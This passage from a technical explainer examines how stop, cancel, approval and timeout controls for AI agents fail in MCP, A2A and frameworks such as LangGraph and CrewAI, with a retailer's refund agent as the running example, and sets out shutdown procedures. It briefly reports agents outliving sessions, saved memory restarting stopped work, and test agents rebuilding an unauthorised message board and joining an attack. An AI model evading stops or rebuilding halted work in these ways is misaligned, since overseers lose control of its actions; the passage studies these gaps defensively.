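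| 02:05:06 | The operator presses Stop and the harness sends `tasks/cancel`. The server sends an empty acknowledgement. | Working |
| 02:05:10 | The harness asks for the status. The worker has not yet read the cancel request. | Working |
| 02:05:12 | Either the worker reads the request before it sends the refund, and stops, or the refund has already gone out and the payment service confirms it. | Cancelled in the first case, completed in the second |
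| 02:05:15 | The harness asks again and learns which it was. | Cancelled or completed |

For nine seconds after pressing Stop, the operator doesn't know whether the customer will get the money. The screen should show "cancelling" during this time. MCP has no such state, so the harness has to add the label.

Both endings follow the rules. A server would also follow them if it acknowledged the request, never read it and processed the refund as usual. Until the task ended, the operator would see "working", the same status returned by a server that was slow to act on the request but would do so.

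The acknowledgement is easy to misread in a log. In Vaswani's example, it contains the server's name and version and a field with the value "complete", which describes the reply message rather than the task. Only the next status query shows that the task is "cancelled".

### Why the designers promised so little

The weak promise was a deliberate change. In Bansal and Chang's proposal, the client cancelled a task by sending a notice, then kept checking to confirm that the status had changed. The November 2025 specification required the server to mark the task as "cancelled" before replying, and to keep that status even if the work then ran to completion. The operator got an immediate answer, but the work could still be running.

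Chang and McCaffrey replaced this with a bare acknowledgement because in many systems one server receives the request while a separate worker does the task and determines whether and when to stop. The server would have to look up the task's state to include it in the reply, and the next status query would usually show the same state. They describe the cancel request as a signal and leave all reporting to `tasks/get`.

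Large services also run many copies of the same server. The client has to put the task ID in a header, a label on the outside of the message, so that the network can route the cancel request to the copy that holds the task. Even then, the request may wait in a queue before a worker reads it. To confirm the stop in its reply, the server would have to hold the connection open until the worker finished, and Tasks was redesigned partly to avoid long-held connections.

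Race conditions are another reason. A specification cannot prevent work from finishing while a cancel request is in transit, so MCP requires both sides to handle this gracefully.

Some tools also can't interrupt their work. A refund tool, for example, can't stop a request that has passed its commit point. Under a rule that every server MUST stop on request, developers of such tools would either break the rule or report stops that hadn't happened.

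These are good reasons for not promising a stop within the reply, but they don't explain why the client can't find out that the server has refused the request. A protocol could acknowledge the cancel request immediately and later report "cancelling" or "cannot cancel", while still letting the worker act in its own time. MCP's status replies have a text field that could carry this information, but the field is optional and software can't rely on its wording.

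Anduril, a defence technology company, has built something closer to this into Lattice, its platform for assigning tasks to agents. Anduril's *Cancel tasks API* describes a call that an operator uses to request a cancellation. If Lattice has not yet sent the task to an agent, it cancels the task at once. An agent that already has the task can accept or reject the request. According to Anduril's *CancelTask* reference page, an agent that can't cancel must attach a rejection error code and a message explaining why.

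The operator has no more power over the agent than in MCP, but a rejection is more informative than a mere acknowledgement. The operator learns that waiting won't help and that it's time to use another kind of stop, and has a record of the reason. An agent that is too broken to answer provides neither benefit.

### What this costs the operator

The status "cancelled" can still be misleading under the newer rules, because much depends on how a server's developers implement them. For example, the built-in handling in MCP's official C# toolkit changes a task's status to "cancelled" before signalling the tool to stop, according to the toolkit's manual, the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* page. Once a task has a terminal status, a later result can't overwrite it.

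With this toolkit, the harness in the timeline's second ending would receive "cancelled" at 02:05:10, while the refund was still in progress. The payment service would confirm the refund two seconds later, and the status would remain "cancelled". The toolkit follows the extension's rules, but its status records only that someone asked for a stop, whether or not the tool stopped.

The same caution applies to Agno, an agent framework that supports A2A's cancel call. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* explains that the reply contains the task and its state. An operator should treat "canceled" in that reply as showing only an intent to cancel until something else confirms that the work has ended. Agno's call also doesn't support remote agents, so it couldn't stop a helper that the retailer reaches as a remote agent. A later section covers measuring whether frameworks' tools really stop after a cancellation.

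The extension also lets a client delete a task's ID as soon as it has sent the cancel. This saves memory when the task is a report that nobody wants any more, but it would be a mistake for a refund. The server can report that the money went out by ending the task as "completed", and a client that has deleted the ID can't look up that status. The retailer's harness should follow Bansal and Chang's earlier advice and keep checking until the task reaches a terminal state. It should do this before the time to live runs out, because the server may then delete the task's record. For anything that moves money, it should also check the payment service's records.

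A Stop button has to cancel both ordinary MCP calls and tasks. Closing the connection cancels an ordinary web call, but not a task whose ID the server has already returned, because tasks are designed to continue without a connection. The server chooses between the two for each request, so the same refund tool could answer order 57 directly and turn order 58 into a task. When the user presses Stop, the harness therefore has to close its open calls and send `tasks/cancel` for every task ID it holds.

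The server must save a new task before returning its ID. If the operator presses Stop in the short gap before the ID arrives, the harness has no ID to cancel and no list in which to find the task. Closing the connection still cancels the original request, and a well-written server would end the new task too, but the extension has no specific rule for this case.

Bansal and Chang had foreseen a version of this problem, so their design let the client choose the task ID and still have it after a lost connection. They warned that if the server chose the ID, a client whose connection failed wouldn't know whether the task existed and couldn't safely try again. In the released versions, the server chose the ID.

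The protocols set no deadline for a cancellation to take effect. The 2025 proposal let a client assume after an unspecified "reasonable timeframe" that the server had not processed its request. The retailer therefore has to choose a deadline, which might be 30 seconds for refunds. If the status is still "working" after that, the operator should stop waiting for the payments company's server and revoke the payment key.

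## Whether actions really wait during a pause or after a cancellation

Developers often build agents on a framework, a library of ready-made code that runs the loop and supplies calls for requesting approval, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. When the retailer's operator presses Stop, the framework's code largely determines which actions still go ahead. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan tested six widely used frameworks and found that each let some actions through during a pause or after a stop.

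### The four-clause stop contract

Khan sets out what an operator would expect from these calls in four clauses:

1. No gated action runs between the request for approval and the decision.
2. A rejected action never runs.
3. Each action runs at most once, even if someone pauses and resumes the run.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or timeout, no further action from that run takes effect.

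A "gated" action is one that the stop is meant to control, and the caller is the program that requested the stop, such as the operator's console. The four clauses only forbid things, so a framework that never did any work would satisfy them.

Khan judges every clause at the commit point, when an effect becomes real. A cancelled refund tool may keep calculating amounts without breaking the fourth clause, but it breaks the clause if it then sends the request that captures the money. Each test therefore has a yes-or-no answer, and harmless leftover computing doesn't count as a failure.

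The contract does not cover requests that had already been sent when the operator pressed Stop. The refund request for order 58 had already left the retailer's server, so it did not breach the contract, even though the amount was wrong.

### Tests on six frameworks

For each kind of fault, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could show it. Khan replaced the model with ordinary functions so that the results didn't depend on a model's output. Each simulated action added a line to an event log at its commit point, and Khan decided in advance which pattern in the log would count as a violation. In the cancellation test, for example, a violation was an action logged after the caller had seen the cancellation. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

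| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after a cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | Yes |
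| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes on a worker thread, no if asynchronous | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | No approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but before the caller gets the timeout error |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph, so the table covers five independent designs. CrewAI's human-input feature prompts a person for comments after a tool has run, so there was no approval pause to test.

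### An approval pauses only its own branch

Suppose the refund agent sends its own emails, and its harness requires approval for large refunds but not for emails. For order 58, the model's reply contains two tool calls, one to refund the customer and one to email them about it. The harness holds the refund and asks the operator to approve it, but sends the email in the meantime. If the operator rejects the refund, the customer has already read that the money is on its way.

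Khan calls this a sibling leak because the two calls belong to the same step. It appeared in every framework that can ask for approval before an action, even though the frameworks organise parallel work differently. OpenAI's runs several tool calls from one model reply, LlamaIndex's uses steps that react to events, and Microsoft's uses steps that pass messages to one another.

LangGraph runs a workflow in rounds. All ready steps start together, and the next round begins when they have finished. An approval request suspends only the step that made it. The other steps in that round still finish, and LangGraph then halts before the next round.

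This follows from an explicit rule in LangGraph's code. In the LangChain forum thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, a user asked how to abort a parallel branch when a safety check fails. According to the reply, an ordinary error in one branch makes LangGraph cancel the others, but an approval request does not.

To check that the fault wasn't limited to the small test workflows, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows of three to eight steps. Each contained one approval request and one to three actions in random positions.

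| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Another branch, same round as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Another branch, later round | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the approval request on the same path | 0 of 363 |

A faster operator couldn't have prevented the leaks, because the parallel action finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that would deliver the operator's answer. In one demonstration, a real web request from the parallel branch arrived 512 milliseconds before the test program's automatic rejection.

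In the last row of the table, actions placed after an approval always waited for it. The retailer can therefore protect its customers by making the email wait for the refund's approval, though this slows the run. The developer has to do this for every action that should wait, because a pause doesn't stop the rest of the run.

### Whether a rejection holds

The second clause fails in Khan's tests only because the first does. The parallel action has already run by the time the operator rejects anything. Later work tested rejection more directly by attaching an approval to the action itself.

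Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested a CrewAI feature that attaches a person's decision to a step in a workflow. In version 1.15.37, all 672 rejections prevented the action, but 336 of 672 approved actions never ran either. CrewAI had recorded the approvals, but it didn't put the approved step back on its schedule after pausing at a point where parallel branches met or the workflow chose a route.

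Under Khan's clauses, this would count as a success because nothing forbidden happened. But the retailer's customers would never receive refunds that the operator had approved. A sound test therefore has to check both that rejected work stops and that approved work finishes.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar fault. When the operator's approvals of two parallel requests arrived in one reply, only one of the actions ran. Deng and colleagues replayed saved actions through LangGraph and OpenAI's framework and found no lost approvals in either.

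Deng and colleagues ran public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting services without much programming. They could compare the results of Approve and Reject in 59 of the workflows, and four of those carried out the action after Reject. Three never checked which answer the person had given, and the fourth wrote "Approved" into the record from its rejection branch. These were mistakes by the workflows' creators, and checking only that an approval step existed would have missed all four.

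An agent may also carry out an action after its approval has been withdrawn. In Agno 3.1.12, Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer, then sent a follow-up message withdrawing that approval and approving a different transfer. In all four cases where they had first approved the original transfer, Agno made it before processing the new message. An operator who approves the refund for order 58 and then writes "do 61 instead" could therefore refund both customers.

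*When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports another gap in Deep Agents, a harness from LangChain, which also makes LangGraph. One approval mode asks a person about all the tool calls in a reply together and records a rejection only as a message, which a later routing step must act on. Custom code can send calls straight to the tools and skip that step. In four of six tests on such a route, a call ran without valid approval, once after a person had rejected it. Another mode, which asks about each call at the point where it runs, worked in all nine of its tests.

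### Resuming can repeat an action

A developer might write one LangGraph step that refunds order 57, asks the operator to approve a refund for order 58, and then issues that refund. When the operator approves, LangGraph runs the step again from its first line, so it refunds order 57 twice.

This mistake is easy to make because the call that asks for approval looks like an ordinary pause in the code. A reply to forum user neel in *Twice execution of agent when using the interrupt* explains that the call in LangGraph raises a special error, which ends the step, rather than pausing at that line and later continuing from the next one. LangGraph's documentation describes the step's restart.

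Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks passed this test because they save the results of finished work and reuse them. LlamaIndex passed because it records which steps have finished. Khan's *Resume Means Resume* reports that LlamaIndex can still repeat the code before a wait in an unfinished step, and that its documentation tells developers to make that code safe to run twice.

Giving each action its own step avoids most of these repeats. In the 1,000 random workflows, LangGraph restarted the approval step every time, but every action that had finished in its own step ran only once. Xia and colleagues saw the same difference when an agent in Deep Agents edited a program. Resuming didn't repeat a finished edit if the harness had saved each edit separately, but it did if they had grouped the finished edit with one awaiting approval. In the grouped case, the duplicate edit stopped the program from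 compiling after an approval. LangGraph's documentation warns against this grouping.

Separate steps don't always help. *Resume Means Resume* also tested what happens after a crash. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused finished work after an approval pause but repeated some of it after Khan killed the process, even though the finished work was in its saved record. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed steps when it restored a run, contrary to its documentation.

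Two people can also answer the same question at once. For example, two operators may have order 58 open in separate windows and both click Approve, with different copies of the retailer's server receiving the clicks. When several processes resumed the same paused run together in Khan's tests of LangGraph, every process carried out the action in 36 of 40 test settings, and at least 93% did in the other four. Answers that arrived one after another caused no repeats. The retailer can guard against duplicate refunds by giving each refund a unique key that the payment service recognises, so that it refuses a second request with the same key.

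### Tools can finish after a cancellation or timeout

In Python, cancellation can stop an asynchronous tool while it waits for something, but it can't stop a synchronous one. Frameworks often run synchronous tools on a separate worker thread so that they don't block other work. Cancelling the run makes the framework stop waiting for the thread, but the tool keeps running on it.

For example, a synchronous refund tool might check an order for ten seconds before it sends the money. If the operator cancels after four seconds, the console can show "cancelled" at once, but the refund still goes out six seconds later. Khan calls such an action an orphan. All five Python frameworks produced one in this test. Khan also tried an asynchronous tool in three of them, and all three cancelled it cleanly.

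Two refund tools with the same name and result can behave differently after a cancellation because only one of their programmers chose an asynchronous library, a difference an operator can't see.

In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools caused orphans. JavaScript represents unfinished work as a promise, an object that will later hold the result. Once the work has started, other code can't interrupt it and can only send an abort signal, which the tool must check for itself. LangGraph.js acknowledged the abort, but the tool kept running and its action took effect.

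The frameworks varied more in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one from outside, and the action still took effect after the caller had seen the timeout. The same happened in LangGraph.js. In CrewAI, the caller got the timeout error only after the overdue tool had finished, so the limit neither shortened the caller's wait nor protected the customer's money. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test.

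OpenAI's framework had the most careful design. It cancelled asynchronous tools cleanly and rejected time limits on synchronous tools, which it couldn't have stopped. Developers therefore find out about the problem while building the agent, before it handles any refunds.

An action that takes effect after a timeout can be worse than one that takes effect after a cancellation, because programs often retry after a timeout. For example, if a refund is still being processed when the program tries again, the retry pays the customer twice.

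### The contrast with Temporal

Temporal, a system for long business processes, is often recommended to developers who need reliable runs. Khan ran the same tests on version 1.31.2 of its server.

Temporal prevented repeated actions by recording the result of every completed action in a history of each run. After a restart, it replays the history and uses the recorded results instead of carrying out the actions again. When Khan shut down the program doing the work and forced a full replay, the action still happened only once.

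The other faults remained. A parallel action ran while the workflow's status was "awaiting decision". After a cancellation, a blocking action still took effect if it sent no heartbeats, but stopped if it did. An action that overran its time limit also took effect after the caller had received the timeout.

Temporal's documentation describes cancellation as cooperative and doesn't suggest that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others. Khan therefore doesn't count these results as departures from documented behaviour. But a retailer that moved its refund agent to Temporal to make the Stop button reliable would solve only one of its four problems.

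### How often models trigger the fault

A sibling leak can happen only when a model makes two tool calls in the same reply. Khan measured how often models do this, using ten invented tasks. Each task had one consequential tool, such as one that issues refunds, and two that only look things up. Each model tried each task 100 times, and a run counted if the model called the consequential tool and a lookup tool in the same reply.

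Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and ran them on three tasks that had often produced the combination. The last column shows in how many of these live runs an action took effect during the approval pause.

| Model | Combined calls, ten tasks | Leaks in live runs, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
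| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0 of 300 |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model never called the consequential tool. The percentages for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek come from a second round of tests, because the service Khan first used may have suppressed parallel calls.

In total, 215 of 1,200 live runs leaked, and every reply with combined calls caused a leak. GPT-4o gave similar results on LlamaIndex and LangGraph.js.

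However, the 215 leaks depend on how Khan built the workflow, with the approval request in one branch and the consequential action, a refund, in another. If the approval had come directly before the refund, LangGraph would have held the refund, as it did in the random workflows, and only the harmless lookup would have gone ahead. The live runs show how often a model's reply turns a misplaced approval into a real leak, not how often a well-placed approval fails.

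On more natural tasks, models mostly requested one consequential call at a time. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call also contained a lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential calls in nine of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

The task matters as much as the model. Khan also wrote five tasks that each needed two separate actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, and GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such tasks aren't unusual, since 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench need at least two changes. The retailer's job also needs two actions for each order, a refund and an email. Trouble is most likely when only one of the two actions requires approval.

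These models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may behave differently. The framework faults don't depend on the model, but leaks could become more or less common if newer models group their calls differently.

Khan found 13 public bug reports from real use that directly described one of these failures: six about repeated work, two about cancellation and five about approvals in parallel branches. None of the five described an action running while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but nobody has yet documented a case outside a test.

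### Did the frameworks promise a barrier?

The main objection to Khan's results is that the frameworks never guaranteed to hold everything during a pause. Parallel branches exist so that work can continue when one of them has to wait. A developer who wanted the email to wait too could have made it depend on the approval.

Khan accepts that no framework published such a promise as a formal specification, and leaves the maintainers to say whether each gap is a bug or a design choice. Khan argues that operators expect more than they get because of names, documentation and advice. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes being able to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and the graph is the whole workflow. A guide on DZone, a site for software developers, says of this kind of pause, "Nothing happens until a decision is made."

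Khan also argues that the expectation is narrow. An operator who requires approval before a refund expects only that the refund won't happen until they agree, not that every branch will stop.

This last reply is weaker than it looks, because LangGraph met that expectation in the random workflows. A refund that needed its own approval waited every time. The leaks involved actions in other branches, and the two sides disagree about whether those actions count as "gated".

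Khan's more persuasive argument is that the person answering an approval request usually sees a screen that reads "paused" and can't see the branches. That person may reasonably think there is time to investigate while another branch is already sending an email. The developer can fix the workflow, but must first learn that "paused" applies to only one branch.

The objection is weaker for cancellations and timeouts. A caller who receives "cancelled" has been told that the run is over, and a diagram of the branches wouldn't show that a worker thread is still going to send money. A framework can avoid giving this false assurance, as OpenAI does by refusing to set a time limit on a tool it can't stop.

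### What has changed in later releases

Khan reports no reply from any of the six projects to the results. As of July 2026, LangGraph's public records show that its developers had fixed three faults in how answers reach parallel approval requests and part of a fourth. They had also opened an issue about a step with two open questions that runs again after only one is answered. Khan treats this issue as evidence that the maintainers meant a pause to work as a barrier. But the issue is about matching answers to questions and doesn't show that they want other branches to wait.

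Khan had also reported that LangGraph could save a finished step's results and its next checkpoint in either order. A crash between the two saves could make the step run again on one machine but not on another. Several developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed fixes were public by July.

A complete repair is hard because it involves a trade-off. Khan argues that a framework has three options when branches run in parallel and an approval suspends only one of them. It can make the other branches wait and lose speed, let their actions through, or have a separate component check each action before it takes effect. Khan built a component for the third option that runs outside the framework, and a later section covers it.

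There is little evidence about cancellation in newer releases. According to the survey of frameworks in *Airlock*, CrewAI 1.15.28 had limits on time and repetitions but no call to stop or cancel a run. It did have a hook that ran before each tool call, which a developer could use to hold an action.

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues repeated Khan's test of a parallel action without its own approval, so their results don't settle whether newer releases still let such an action run during a pause. Users reported that LangGraph's 1.1 releases introduced two new faults in resuming runs, but Khan found neither in version 1.2.9. Because upgrades can introduce faults, a retailer that has checked its Stop button would need to check it again after each one.

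## How far a stop reaches: child processes, helper agents and outside services

The scope of a stop is the set of running work that it ends. One Stop button may end a single tool, another a single agent, and a third everything the task has started. The retailer's refund task began as one loop, but by 2 a.m. it might have started all of this:

| Work the refund agent started | Why it can outlive the agent | What ends it |
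|---|---|---|
| A shell command that exports the night's orders, and the programs that command starts | They are separate processes | Signals to the whole group of processes |
| A job set for 3 a.m. to retry failed refunds | The server's scheduler starts it without the agent | Deleting the schedule entry |
| The helper that emails customers | It has its own loop | A cancel passed on to the helper |
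| A fraud check at another company | That company's agent has accepted the task | A cancel call, if the other agent obeys it |
| Refund instructions queued at the payment service | The service has accepted them | The service's own cancel call, while they are pending |

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds webhooks (addresses that a service calls when an event occurs), reservations, and credentials that the agent has passed on. In its example, an operator receives a successful reply to a cancel request, revokes the task's access token and sees the task's process exit. All three signs of a stop are accurate, but a remote worker can still act on a message that the task had queued earlier.

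### Ending a process tree

When one program starts another, the first is the parent and the second is its child. Children can start children of their own, forming a process tree. On Unix systems, when a parent ends, the operating system gives its children a new parent and they keep running.

ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation*, a note from the makers of an agent framework, describes a case in which the Stop button misled an operator. The operator approved a command that waits for two minutes, then pressed Stop. The browser promptly showed the tool as interrupted, but the command and the shell that ran it were still running. The framework had only stopped waiting for the result. Killing the shell alone would not have been enough, because the command, its child process, could have kept running.

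*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user report, describes a similar fault in the Cursor code editor in May 2026. Several test programs that an agent had started kept using the processor heavily after the user closed the editor, and no window in the editor showed them.

ConnectOnion's repair follows a common Unix procedure:

1. The harness starts the command in a new session, which also puts it in a new process group. Any children normally join the same group.
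2. On Stop, the harness sends SIGTERM, the polite request to end, to the whole group.
3. It waits for a short grace period, so that programs can save their work and close their connections.
4. If anything in the group is still running, the harness sends SIGKILL, which no program can refuse.

The new process group in the first step lets the harness signal the command and its descendants without also signalling itself. But a child that starts its own session leaves the group, so the signals don't reach it.

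Linux control groups are more reliable, because such a child stays in its control group. systemd, the program that manages services on many Linux machines, signals every process in a service's control group by default when it stops the service. A developer can configure it to stop only the main process, but its manual advises against this because the other processes may keep running while the service counts as stopped.

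systemd also sends SIGCONT straight after SIGTERM, so that a frozen process wakes and can respond. This has an awkward consequence for an operator who freezes a refund tool and then decides to end it. If the tool ignores SIGTERM, it can go on issuing refunds until the grace period runs out. SIGKILL works on a frozen process without waking it, so it is the better choice when the tool's next action is the danger.

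The Model Context Protocol's draft rules give the same sequence for tool servers that run as local programs. The harness should close the server's input, wait for it to exit, and force it to end if it doesn't. On Windows, which lacks Unix signals, the draft suggests Job Objects, a feature that manages several processes as a unit. The rules refer to the server's process, so a harness that kills only the script that launched it may leave the server running.

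### Passing a cancellation to helper agents

Some products have separate stop controls for an agent and its helpers. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists one shortcut that cancels the current input or reply and another, pressed twice within three seconds, that kills all the session's background subagents. According to Anthropic's guide to the product's agent view, a session dispatched from that view keeps running after the user closes the view. This is useful for long jobs, but it means the user has to stop the session another way.

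If the helpers run inside the same harness, they can share one abort signal. The coding-agent engine in *Sema Code* (2026) does this so that the user can interrupt the whole tree of agents at any point. The harness in *Agentao* (2026) can cancel a turn, a single tool call or a background helper, and passes the cancellation down to tools that support it.

Helpers on other machines need messages and a record of who started what. A cancellation could travel through the refund task like this:

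1. The harness marks the task as "cancelling" and refuses to start any more work for it.
2. It finds every piece of work whose recorded parent is that task, and sends each one a cancel request.
3. Each helper does the same for its own children.
4. A task reports "cancelled" only when all its children have reached a terminal state.

Without the first step, a new helper could start just after the harness had read the list of children. Without the last step, the operator could see "cancelled" while a helper's helper was still emailing customers.

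Each piece of work needs a record of its identifier, its parent's identifier, the machine it runs on, the permissions it uses and its current state. The harness must write this record before the work begins, or a crash between the two steps will leave a child that no list contains. The runtime beneath *Airlock* checks the permissions, records the child and queues its task in a single database transaction, so either all three happen or none does.

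Cancelling one helper can also disturb work that depends on it. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a manager agent divides a job among several workers. Cancelling a subtask kills its process and puts a "cancelled" marker in place of its result, and subtasks that were waiting for the result then go ahead. If the retailer had an agent that totals the night's refunds, it might treat the marker as an ordinary result and report a total that leaves out some payments. The manager therefore has to update the dependencies as well as stop the worker.

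### Work that parentage doesn't capture

Suppose the refund agent saved its wrong amounts in a shared file, and the accounts department's agent then read that file. The accounts agent isn't a child of the refund task, so a cancellation that passes only from parent to child won't reach it.

*Airlock* measured this problem in a smart home. A planning agent gave a household assistant a device schedule with a bad entry, and the assistant began sending wrong commands to a lamp. An alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. With no intervention, the assistant then sent an average of 13 more wrong commands per run. Rejecting the planner's schedule when the alert came prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it. Blocking all device commands protected the lamp but also stopped an unrelated agent that was operating other devices correctly.

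*Airlock*'s own method records which data each agent reads, traces the bad data forward and halts only the work that data has reached. It prevented every wrong lamp command and left the unrelated agent running, but stopping the faulty team did the same. After the late alert, neither method preserved any of the assistant's correct answers. The advantage of *Airlock*'s method was clearer in a wider set of workflows, where it preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also blocked every faulty action.

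Cancelling only actions already in a queue would have achieved little. When the alert came, just one of the 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented across those workflows had been issued. Agents that hadn't yet run would produce the other 75.

A stop can also reach too far. If the email helper serves both the refund task and the delivery department, killing it would stop the delivery notices too. Zhu and Wang propose recording every source of authority behind each piece of work. The helper may then continue only work that the delivery department independently authorises, and must not use that permission to finish the refund emails.

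### When a cancel request reaches the wrong server

Busy services run several copies of the same server, and a cancel request may arrive at a copy that isn't running the task. tRPC Group's *Cancel Route*, a manual page for an agent framework that supports AG-UI, explains that by default each copy tracks only the tasks it is running. A request that lands on another copy usually returns "404 Not Found". With four copies and random routing, three out of four cancel requests would reach the wrong copy.

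A request gets the same "not found" reply if the task has already finished or if the user or conversation identifier is wrong. An operator who takes "not found" to mean "finished" could therefore leave the refunds running. It is safer to treat the task's status as unknown and check the original run.

Developers can switch on a version of cancellation that works across copies. The copy that receives the request leaves a signal in shared storage, and the copy running the task checks for it once a second by default. A success reply then means only that the signal reached the storage. If the storage is down, the cancellation may fail. The original run's stream of events is better evidence that the run has stopped, because the framework closes it with a terminal event after the run has ended.

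When another company runs an agent, the operator can't see its copies, helpers or processes, because A2A doesn't expose an agent's inner workings. If the fraud-check agent has handed part of its work to a third company, only the fraud-check company can pass the cancellation on.

A harness that has lost its identifiers can still use A2A's task list to request every task still working in a given conversation. But in the second part of the A2A guide, Ghumare warns that the toolkits keep tasks in memory by default. If the fraud-check server restarts, the list may be empty even though a program the server started elsewhere is still running.

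### Shutting down in the right order

Stopping an agent can trigger another process. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a program that launches a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Many services use such signals for good reasons. The retailer might have a monitor that starts a new copy of the refund agent whenever the first one stops sending its signal. If the operator kills the agent at 2:05, the monitor could have a replacement issuing the same wrong amounts by 2:06.

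Lu's rule for this case is to disable the triggered task before stopping the agent. If the agent runs a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Lu doesn't give a full sequence, but these rules and the problems above suggest one:

1. Block new tasks, helpers and payments for the run.
2. Disable monitors, automatic restarts and anything else that would react to the agent's silence.
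3. Hand any essential service to a replacement.
4. Delete scheduled jobs and cancel tasks that haven't started.
5. Cancel the helpers and outside tasks, then end the agent and its process tree.
6. Revoke the run's remaining access, except what staff need to check its effects.
7. Check that nothing is still running or able to restart.

The block on new work comes first because an agent that loses its email helper may start another. The records that guide the shutdown must also be kept outside the agent's control, as Lu requires, so that the agent can't alter them and they remain after it stops.

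In Lu's design, the last step is a check by an independent verifier, a separate program that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. When harm is under way, the shutdown should happen first, without waiting for this check. If records are incomplete, the stop has to be cruder and may interrupt unrelated tasks. Lu offers this as a design pattern and doesn't measure how well it works.

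Checking each service separately can still miss work that is moving between them. Zhu and Wang describe one service that reports an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and a second that reports an empty incoming queue just before it accepts that message. Both reports are true, but together they wrongly suggest that everything has stopped. The remedy is to check that every message sent has been accepted, been rejected or expired.

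Their protocol then returns one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped, or indeterminate. If a service doesn't respond, the verdict is indeterminate, however long the wait. The retailer would get that verdict if the payment service offered no way to check on pending refunds.

### What remains after everything has stopped

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerously half done. A system can stop completely without reaching a safe state. Suppose the retailer has another agent that moves its online checkout to a new server, and an operator kills the agent after it has switched off the old server but before it has started the new one. No process is still running, but the shop can't take payments. A controlled stop would have taken perhaps a minute longer, and would have finished the move or switched the old server back on.

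For the refund agent, a faster stop is better, because every extra minute could mean more wrong payments. At one refund every six seconds, a 30-second controlled stop could let five more through. The operator can avoid this if the harness blocks new refunds immediately and uses the 30 seconds only to record the answer for order 58.

Refunds that have already gone out need compensating actions, an idea that comes from databases. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) recounts, a "saga" splits a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* sorts actions by whether this is possible, and requires explicit permission in advance for any that can't be undone. Order 58 might sort like this:

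| Step | Compensation | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the order as refunded | Remove the mark | Yes |
| Pay the refund | Charge the customer again, which the bank may decline | Partly |
| Email the customer | Send a correction, though the customer has read the first email | No |

Compensation can repeat the original mistake. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for having a model work out the inputs to each compensating call, because the model may invent them. The retailer's refund agent, having just miscalculated a night's refunds, would be a poor choice to calculate the repayments. In *Agent libOS*, any compensation would need separate authorisation from the original action. The retailer would want separate authorisation for the repayments too, because a thorough stop will already have revoked the refund agent's payment key.

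*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If the retailer traced the wrong amounts to one faulty price list, it could use those links to find which customers to contact.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services do part of the job. A payment service would accept an identifier for the agent's whole task, pass it to any other service it calls, and reverse everything under that identifier on request. Or it would treat each refund as tentative until the retailer confirmed it. Tentative refunds would have made the 2 a.m. stop much simpler, because the operator could have declined to confirm the batch. Most services can't do this yet, and customers would wait longer for correct refunds.

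An agent's saved memory can also restart stopped work. The refund agent might have left itself a note to retry any batch that didn't finish. Its next run would read the note and issue the wrong refunds again, even if no process or schedule had survived from the night before. Lu therefore requires staff to disable saved instructions that could restart the work, and to review any stored state before a new run reuses it.

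Even a clean memory doesn't help if the conditions that caused the problem remain. *Airlock* recounts that OpenAI's test agents built an unauthorised message board in July 2026. The experiments were halted and the storage behind the board was wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

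## How tests check that an agent honours a stop, and what a pass shows

If the retailer had tested its Stop button, it could have found many of these problems before the night of the wrong refunds. A conformance test checks whether a program does what a written specification requires. Specifications differ widely in what they require of a stop, so a pass can mean anything from "the messages had the right format" to "the whole system stopped".

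### Four levels of conformance

| Level | What the test checks | What the tester needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The cancel request and its reply have the right form | The messages |
| States | The task moves only between states that the specification allows | The messages over time |
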